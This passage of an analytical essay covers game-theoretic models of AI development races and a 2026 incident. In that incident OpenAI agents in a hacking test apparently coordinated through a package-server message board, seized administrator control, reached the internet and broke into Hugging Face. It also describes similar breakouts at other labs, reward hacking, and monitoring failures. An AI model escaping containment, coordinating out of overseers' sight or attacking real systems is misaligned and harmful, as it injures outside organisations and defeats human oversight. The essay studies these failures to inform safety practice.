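Suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by D. How safe can the leader afford to be? If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing safety below s − D, because it has to make up its lack of ability by skipping precautions. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D, which is also what winning is worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the probability that the leader's AI works multiplied by the follower's payoff from that success. The follower therefore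 stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

A leader that takes more precautions than D/e loses the race. (If D is larger than e, the leader can afford complete safety.)

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of success. It has no reason to do so, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own, and half of the leader's 40% chance is 20%. With e = 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success, so it would accept any chance of succeeding itself. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

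In this model, the most reckless team does not win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which generalises the model, gives the follower's safety as (1 − e)D/e. In the example, that is 0.2 when e = 0.5 and zero when e = 1, so the leader is safer in both cases. The race explains why a front-runner takes fewer precautions than it would like, but some other factor is needed to put the riskiest team in front.

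Armstrong and colleagues also ask how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the gap between the best two shrinks. But the danger can fall when teams know only their own capability and differ widely in it. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% when µ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when µ = 6. When µ = 6, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

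Knowing more about capabilities also usually raises the risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, even its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it cuts fewer. But when enmity (e) and µ are both low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if they are private.

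The original model also excludes luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a parameter for "decisiveness", the degree to which a small lead guarantees victory. When decisiveness is low, a team gains little by cutting corners, and public information becomes safer than private information. They cite the missile race of the 1950s, in which the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. The result for low decisiveness weakens the claim that ignorance is safer, at least for AI, where a company a few weeks behind can still win through luck or a better idea.

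### When a racer also misjudges the danger

Real developers both make errors and compete, and the two problems compound. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) treats a shared optimism bias as a separate problem from the curse, because it can mislead even a single actor. If all five developers in the earlier example overestimate the value of a release by 0.5 on average, each goes ahead 31% of the time instead of 16%, and the chance that at least one does rises from 58% to 84%.

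Competition also lowers the standard for release. A company that expects a rival to release anyway may accept an estimate of −0.5, and some company policies allow weaker safeguards once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. With both the bias and the lower standard, each developer goes ahead half the time, and the chance that at least one does is 97%.

Misjudgement also changes who wins the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team knows how likely its own AI is to work. Suppose instead that the follower overestimates its own chance of success by an amount b but judges the leader's correctly, as people do when they think accidents happen to others. Overtaking now looks to it as if it were worth s − D + b, and the leader can afford only

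s ≤ (D − b)/e

With D = 0.2, e = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. The leader judges everything correctly and still wins, but it has to cut its precautions because a rival is overconfident. If the leader doesn't notice the overconfidence and keeps its safety at 0.4, the follower overtakes it with safety just below 0.2. The riskiest developer then comes first, and the chance of disaster is again about 80%.

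A developer's own risk culture should matter most when it has a large lead. With a lead of 0.5 and e = 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety despite the competition. But if its staff believe that safety of 0.9 is as good as perfect, they have no reason to go further, and they run a 10% risk that no competitor forced on them. In a close race, the beliefs of the company just behind the leader may matter as much as the leader's own.

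### How well do the assumptions fit AI companies?

AI developers' errors are probably correlated, because the companies read the same research, hire one another's staff and run similar tests. Correlation weakens the unilateralist's curse. If the correlation between any two of the five developers' errors were 0.5, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58%, the figure for independent errors, to about 41%. If all five made exactly the same error, it would fall to 16%, the same as for one developer.

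When all developers make the same mistake, none of them will object to it, and comparing notes won't expose it. Similar technology may also make the race worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that premature deployment becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more correlated. It also finds an opposite effect, because a company may hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

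Both models also assume that nothing prevents a bad decision from causing harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that society often builds safeguards against this. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of trials will test it for them. Armstrong thought the curse would matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three. Frontier AI has no equivalent of a drug trial run by outsiders with the power to refuse approval. A developer's internal reviews could provide some of that protection, but only if the reviewers don't share the optimism of the people they review.

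Some safety helps sell a product, but the race model counts only the performance a team gives up for it. Suppose a team regains a fraction k of that performance, for instance because customers want a reliable model. Its score becomes c − (1 − k)s, and the leader can maintain safety of D/((1 − k)e). If k = 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and e = 1 can maintain safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. At k = 1, safety no longer lowers the score and the race does no harm.

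The value of k depends on the kind of safety. Customers soon notice a coding agent that deletes their files, and they may leave for a competitor. They are unlikely to notice whether the developer protected the model's files from theft, or tested whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. For some precautions k may be negative, as when a model refuses legitimate security work because it looks like an attack. Commercial pressure therefore supports everyday reliability much better than it supports protection against the rare catastrophes that capability thresholds are about.

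The chance of a harmful release also rises with the number of companies able to make it. With three developers, at least one would make the release 40% of the time, compared with 58% for five and 87% for the twelve companies that had frontier safety frameworks in December 2025. The curse is therefore mildest just after the first crossing and grows as others catch up. A model with downloadable weights could help them catch up faster, since anyone can run it and nobody can recall it.

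A race with few developers can still be unsafe, because the level of safety a leader can maintain without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. With e = 0.5, a leader 0.05 ahead of its only rival can maintain safety of up to 0.1, while one 0.2 ahead of nine rivals can maintain up to 0.4.

In newer models, too, extra competitors mostly add danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. The economist Li Gan (2026) finds a partial exception in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. If each additional lab brings its own fixed hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

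Some AI companies were founded by people who were already worried about AI. Their good intentions don't remove the unilateralist's curse, because that model already assumes everyone has good intentions. In the race model, the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety, because the derivation of the leader's safety level, D/e (its lead divided by enmity), uses only the follower's payoffs. A public-spirited leader that is 0.2 ahead of a hostile rival can maintain a safety level of 0.2, the same as a hostile leader could. A public-spirited follower does more good, because it lets the leader slow down.

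Founders who fear AI can also have high enmity towards their rivals. A founder who believes, as Coxon said Anthropic's staff do, that no one else will act responsibly may regard a rival's success as only slightly better than a disaster. In the model, that belief pushes e towards 1. It would help if founders thought a competitor's success was nearly as good as their own, but people who have just started a competing company rarely think that.

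### Does greater danger slow the race?

In the original race model, companies can cut precautions but can't stop and wait. Several models from 2025 and 2026 let companies wait, but their results differ on whether a frightening enough catastrophe would make companies do so.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter a company from deploying first. Suppose a company would lose C in a catastrophe that will happen with probability q whichever company deploys first. Deploying is worth the prize minus qC, and waiting is worth −qC. The qC terms cancel when the two are compared, so the company deploys however large C is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets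 worse.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two companies can each choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of disaster, and the risk doesn't fall as the gap widens. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a flat-out race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. In between, both outcomes are stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

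These two models differ over whether a company's restraint reduces the total risk. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting changes who causes the catastrophe but not its probability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk comes from whichever company is furthest ahead, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer, including itself. If waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe from q to r, then deploying adds (q − r)C to the company's expected loss, and a large enough C will deter it from deploying.

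How much waiting helps depends on the developer's lead. A developer that crosses a threshold a year ahead of everyone else can remove most of the immediate danger by waiting. If three rivals are a month behind, waiting delays the danger by about a month. Tan also contrasts the model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Its players decide before a race begins, whereas Tan's are already in one.

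The reasoning can also apply to governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two powers choosing between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. If a power thinks catastrophe is sufficiently worse than losing the race, pausing can best serve its own interests. In one such case, each side would pause if it were confident that the other would, so the outcome depends on diplomatic trust.

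A company is deterred by the danger it perceives, so one whose staff think the danger is low will race under conditions where a well-informed company would pause. Its rival, seeing this, has less reason to hold back. Risk culture therefore matters more in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Tan's, where even a company that estimates the danger perfectly would race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that both kinds of situation can arise in one model. Up to a critical market size, companies expect to gain from building AI as capable as people at most mental work. Above it, they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda explained why to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could account for executives who warn of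 disaster while spending billions on development, even if they are sincere and don't underestimate the danger.

### What can one cautious developer change?

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international means of slowing AI down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single lab from slowing down alone. Gan models this competition during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. If only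 one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and most of the benefit is lost.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons are more useful than the totals. Gan separates two reasons for racing: each lab wants the prize for being first, and each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between the chance of catastrophe when labs race and the chance when they coordinate. If the racing chance is 25% instead of 75%, it closes 69%. The contest accounts for less of the gap when the other reason is removed first, and averaging the two orders puts its share at 65% in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case. The contest therefore matters a great deal, but its exact share depends on the method of calculation.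 Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without restricting speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single company. In their model, a company that can credibly commit to moving cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. Credibility matters because a pledge that a company can withdraw when a rival catches up gives the rival little reason to slow down.

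Warning publicly about a danger may even lead rivals to speed up. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory that discovers a hazard is also more likely to have made rapid progress. A competitor that hears its public warning therefore learns that the danger is real and that the laboratory is probably further ahead than it seemed. The competitor speeds up if it fears falling behind more than it fears the hazard. When Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, rivals learned about both a danger and Anthropic's lead.

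Fudenberg and Koh find that companies have more trouble sustaining a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the original race model, by contrast, having less information was usually safer. The two results concern different decisions. In the original model, teams choose their precautions once, and may take more risk if they see that a rival is close. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that interact repeatedly and need to see each other's progress to keep to an agreement.

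In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. But real companies publish late and selectively, and their foreign rivals can read what they publish.

All of this assumes that people respond to a race roughly as the mathematics predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with human players who chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain the pattern. Unlike the players, chief executives have colleagues, lawyers and much more to lose. But the result suggests that a company's willingness to take risks isn't fixed, and that a careful developer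 might become careless after falling behind.

A laggard doesn't always gamble, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The company to worry about is a capable one that is close behind its rival and strongly opposed to that rival winning.

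## Why were the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion not acted on?

The race models treat safety as a level that a company chooses. In practice, much of that level depends on smaller decisions, such as whether the person on call stops a test when an alarm goes off. The best-documented example comes from the run-up to the July 2026 intrusion, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, but each time the work continued or soon resumed.

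The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes with many of its product safeguards switched off, because the test can't measure the attack skills of a model that refuses to attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without free access to the internet. But the agents shared an internal package server, which supplied approved software, and nearly everything that went wrong happened through that server.

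### What staff saw

Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet. Around that time "an internal team" saw both an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it concluded.

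The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and move through the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They appear not to have known that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted the decision not to stop the run.

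The agents then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders who came to repair it on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other evidence of administrator-level control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. Rebuilding the server also unintentionally wiped the message board. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board at the time and did not see why the agents' communication mattered. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen activity on it in May.

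The cyber tests restarted on 7 July. Agents had internet access again by the early hours of 8 July, and later that day they set up a new board. They got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and continued until 13 July without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

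Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only after a 19 July alert about its agents' activity against its own research systems. It connected the two events on 20 July and publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

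The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the test runs until 17:37. In that time, agents gained control of a machine in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys.

OpenAI also had evidence that nobody had examined. When it later reviewed its training records, it found that agents had probed the limits of their environment more often as one training run went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced the origins of the breach to 7 May at the Black Hat security conference in early August. Three weeks after the conference, the technical report listed a stray file that agents had left on the server on 20 April.

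### What would have triggered a halt?

OpenAI already had an incident response plan, but its report describes no rule that told on-call staff when a model's behaviour should end a test. OpenAI began adding such rules after the attack. They will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to bypass security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

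Under these rules, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to escalate it. The alert of 27 June would probably have stopped the run, since responders had confirmed that it was real, though much depends on how severe they judged it. The discovery of 5 July interrupted the tests for about two days. A named person would now have to approve the restart, but that person could have made the same mistake if they hadn't known about the message board. On 19 July, the shutdown should have started about five hours sooner.

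OpenAI's frontier safety framework might also have required a temporary halt. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported experts' view that the models may have reached a risk category that calls for one. The article appeared after the attack, but some of the evidence was available earlier. By 6 July, security staff knew that agents had found and used a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. A single flaw falls well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires attacks on "many" hardened and critical systems. It was still evidence of what the model could do, obtained outside the official scoring.

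The security staff treated the flaw as a bug to fix and promptly reported it to JFrog. OpenAI's chronology mentions no referral before the Hugging Face attack to its Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether models have crossed capability thresholds. If nobody made one, the incident responders knew more about the model's abilities than the group responsible for rating them.

### Does normalization of deviance explain it?

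The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case of disregarded warnings in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found heat damage to a ring in 1981, after the shuttle program's second flight, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, decided the joint still had enough safety margin, and approved further flights, which returned safely. When engineers found more damage, they could compare it with damage they had already accepted.

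The night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't prove that the seal would fail, and their managers gave in after NASA officials challenged them.

Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, and that each review had slightly raised the amount of damage considered acceptable. This contradicted a popular explanation at the time, that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

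Something similar could happen to people who monitor AI tests. Suppose one alert in fifty from a hacking test marks the start of a serious escape. Staff who always let the test continue would be right 98% of the time. After twenty alerts, they would have a two-in-three chance of having been right every time, and they would probably feel more confident, even though each alert was as likely as before to mark a serious escape.

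The decision of 27 June seems to have come from this kind of habit. OpenAI's staff were used to seeing agents cheat. The company says all current frontier models engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way their developers didn't intend. Most cases are simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. Someone who sees such shortcuts all the time might take a message board for another one.

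The behaviour looked even more ordinary because this was a hacking test. Newport's *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* argued that systems in this kind of test are built to get past network restrictions and break into servers, and blamed the incident on OpenAI's sloppiness. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Scientific American, also rejected the idea that the agent had run amok. Newport's point helps explain why an alert about hacking might not alarm the people running the test. But the agents' job was to attack the programs assigned to them, not OpenAI's own server. The responders of 27 June knew that the agents were using that server and still let the run continue.

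The rest of the sequence fits Vaughan's idea less well. Engineers and managers at NASA formally reviewed the same kind of damage repeatedly over several years. At OpenAI, different groups saw different parts of the problem within six weeks, and the leaders who dealt with the July compromise couldn't have got used to the message board because they hadn't heard about it.

Another of Vaughan's terms, structural secrecy, better describes the failure between May and July. It means that an organisation's division of work keeps information from those who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. A research team saw odd behaviour by a model, a security team saw odd traffic on a network, and nobody with authority over the tests connected the two. OpenAI explains the failure similarly in its report, saying that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the traditional categories of safety or security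 incident.

Normalization, in which staff grow used to warning signs, may have played a larger part than the published record shows. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. This would suggest normalization only if staff knew about it at the time and carried on, rather than learning of it from the later investigation. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing how many earlier alerts from hacking tests its on-call staff had closed as expected behaviour, and why.

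### Missing rules, weekend shifts and hindsight

Missing procedures are the best-supported explanation for what happened on 27 June. OpenAI says its on-call staff "advised" against stopping, but does not say whom they advised or who could have overruled them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that weaknesses in how the company escalated and responded to early signs contributed to the incident. Staff with no rule to follow would have had to justify stopping an expensive run on their own judgement, in a situation few people had faced.

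But companies choose which procedures to write, and OpenAI had protected its products much better than its tests. Its monitors, which scan models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, covered many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack happened. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The models customers use also come with instructions and software controls that limit what they do. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's set-up to the same test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

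Switching off some of these protections made sense, since the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. But monitoring can be done without limiting a model's performance. Without it, a persistent research model had less supervision than many of the models that OpenAI's engineers used to write code. The model wasn't meant for release, and internal use of this kind is easy to overlook.

The evidence for thin staffing is weaker. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, responders found the compromised server on Sunday 5 July, during the Independence Day weekend, and the alert of 19 July came on another Sunday, so the people on call may have had fewer experts to consult. However, OpenAI hasn't published its rotas, and on 5 July its staff had a rebuilt server running within about five and a half hours of opening a security incident. They could work quickly at a weekend when a failure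 was obvious and delayed research, but the message board hadn't delayed anyone's work.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known colonial war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when they tried to answer as if they didn't know it. Readers of OpenAI's chronology also know the outcome, and they see only the few alerts that came before the intrusion, not the unknown number of other alerts that led to nothing.

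Each group should be judged by what it knew at the time. On 27 June, nobody could have been expected to predict that agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later, but the responders had established that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network. By the evening of 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken over a server. This was enough to show that the test environment had failed to contain the agents, but OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood the extent of the failure. The company has been slightly inconsistent about how much blame it accepts, writing in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in an article published the same day that they "should have".

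### Did pressure to ship play a part?

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article carried in Business Standard, reports that two OpenAI employees warned top executives about this kind of gap months before the attack. They wrote in emails that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

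The employees' complaint is the strongest evidence that culture contributed. The Times saw the messages, and the complaint matches the weakness in monitoring that OpenAI later identified. It also counts against explanations based only on hindsight or missing rules, because employees had pointed out the problem in advance and management had put the schedule first. There is no public information about what the employees wanted OpenAI to monitor, or how, so their proposal might not have caught these agents.

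The Times also reported that independent security researchers had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal communications and users' chat logs, and that the company at first disregarded them. If that is right, the weakness extended beyond tests of unusual new models. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its own systems. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

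David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, made a broader complaint in The Atlantic in October 2026. Robinson had helped draft the company's risk management framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), Robinson wrote that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without the level of careful control the work needed. Robinson had just resigned over the company's culture and so was not a neutral witness, but few people would have had a better view of how OpenAI prepared its releases.

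None of this shows that a deadline caused the decision of 27 June. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype with no release date, although OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, in the same tests. The on-call staff may never have thought about a launch. In Vaughan's account of NASA, schedule pressure was mostly indirect: people had absorbed the need to keep to schedule so thoroughly that carrying on seemed normal and stopping needed a special reason. OpenAI staff would have learned the same lesson from executives' answers to earlier warnings.

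### What the outside inquiry could not examine

An independent investigation might have distinguished between these explanations. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, but only to study the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The investigation therefore did not review the decisions that OpenAI's staff made in May and June.

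The researchers spent six days on site instead of the planned two. OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period for them to study, but almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, which the company provided several times. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The three researchers also had far too much material to read. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found no case of the model lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

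OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits that its researchers didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and negotiating the text. The researchers stand by their findings, which are detailed and often unflattering to the agents. But an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for the next invitation would find it harder to publish unflattering findings about the company's managers.

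OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, and says it is still reviewing how its own processes shaped the response. Until it publishes that review or lets outsiders question the people who were on call, the main account of their reasoning will be a few sentences from OpenAI. A dispute that began in October over the company's dismissal of three safety employees may make staff more reluctant to speak. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

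### Did other organisations make the same mistakes?

OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic, which has a more cautious reputation, had similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

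Meta and Google also had incidents. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed one, and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute also tested a frontier model with little protection, and commercial pressure to ship can't explain why, because the institute is a government body with no product to launch. In the July 2026 test, which had internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling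 the model that its target was a real and unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

These organisations faced a similar technical problem. They were testing persistent agents on tasks that reward breaking into systems, and had reduced safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. They relied on the test environment to contain the consequences. Difficult tests make the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR also notes that other companies' agents have built improvised message boards.

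The containment failures differed, however. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents broke through several barriers by exploiting previously unknown flaws. A careful configuration check could have prevented Anthropic's incidents but might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI arguably had the harder containment problem.

OpenAI's case stands out because staff had seen the problem beforehand. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the shutdown of the tests on 19 July. The public accounts of the other incidents don't describe a comparable series of warnings. The other organisations may have had none, missed them or not disclosed them. Although shared technology can explain why agents at several companies got out, there must be another reason why people who had noticed agents getting out allowed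 a test to continue.

A similar culture across the industry could also produce similar failures. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed OpenAI's poor controls and careless training that made its models prone to such behaviour. He added that other AI companies weren't much better, 杨 reports.

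OpenAI's systems have had the most known incidents, with more than ten unprompted attempts to break into organisations' systems, including US government websites. This count is a poor measure of risk culture because it depends on how many agents a company runs, how closely it monitors them and how much it is willing to disclose. A developer that monitored nothing could report no incidents. The time between the first warning and the decision to stop would be a better measure, but so far only OpenAI has published enough detail for outsiders to calculate it.

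## What have developers done when a model reached a threshold?

In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's on-call staff had no rule for when to stop a test. The company did have a rule for models that became dangerous enough at hacking, and it first applied the strictest part of that rule in August 2026, to GPT-6 Astra.

### Twenty-seven days

OpenAI's announcements give this sequence:

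- Late July: After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.)
- 7 August: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements.
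- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many smaller jobs involving Astra.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.
- 1 September: OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same post, it judged the safeguards good enough for release.
- 3 September: OpenAI released Astra, 27 days after the first notice.

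OpenAI began the two-week pause in response to the intrusion, before it suspected that Astra was Critical. Its response to the threshold was narrower. It tightened security, monitored everything Astra did with tools, and stopped work that couldn't meet the new standard.

OpenAI's framework requires a halt to the development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Between 7 August and 1 September, when Astra was officially considered possibly Critical, OpenAI continued training that met the stricter rules. By the time OpenAI made its finding, it had also decided that the safeguards were adequate, so the framework did not require a halt. This is a defensible way to apply the rule, since its purpose is to get safeguards in place, but it means the rule has not yet been tested on a model whose safeguards weren't ready.

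The 27 days may not be the length of the delay either, since OpenAI's announcements don't give Astra's planned release date.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

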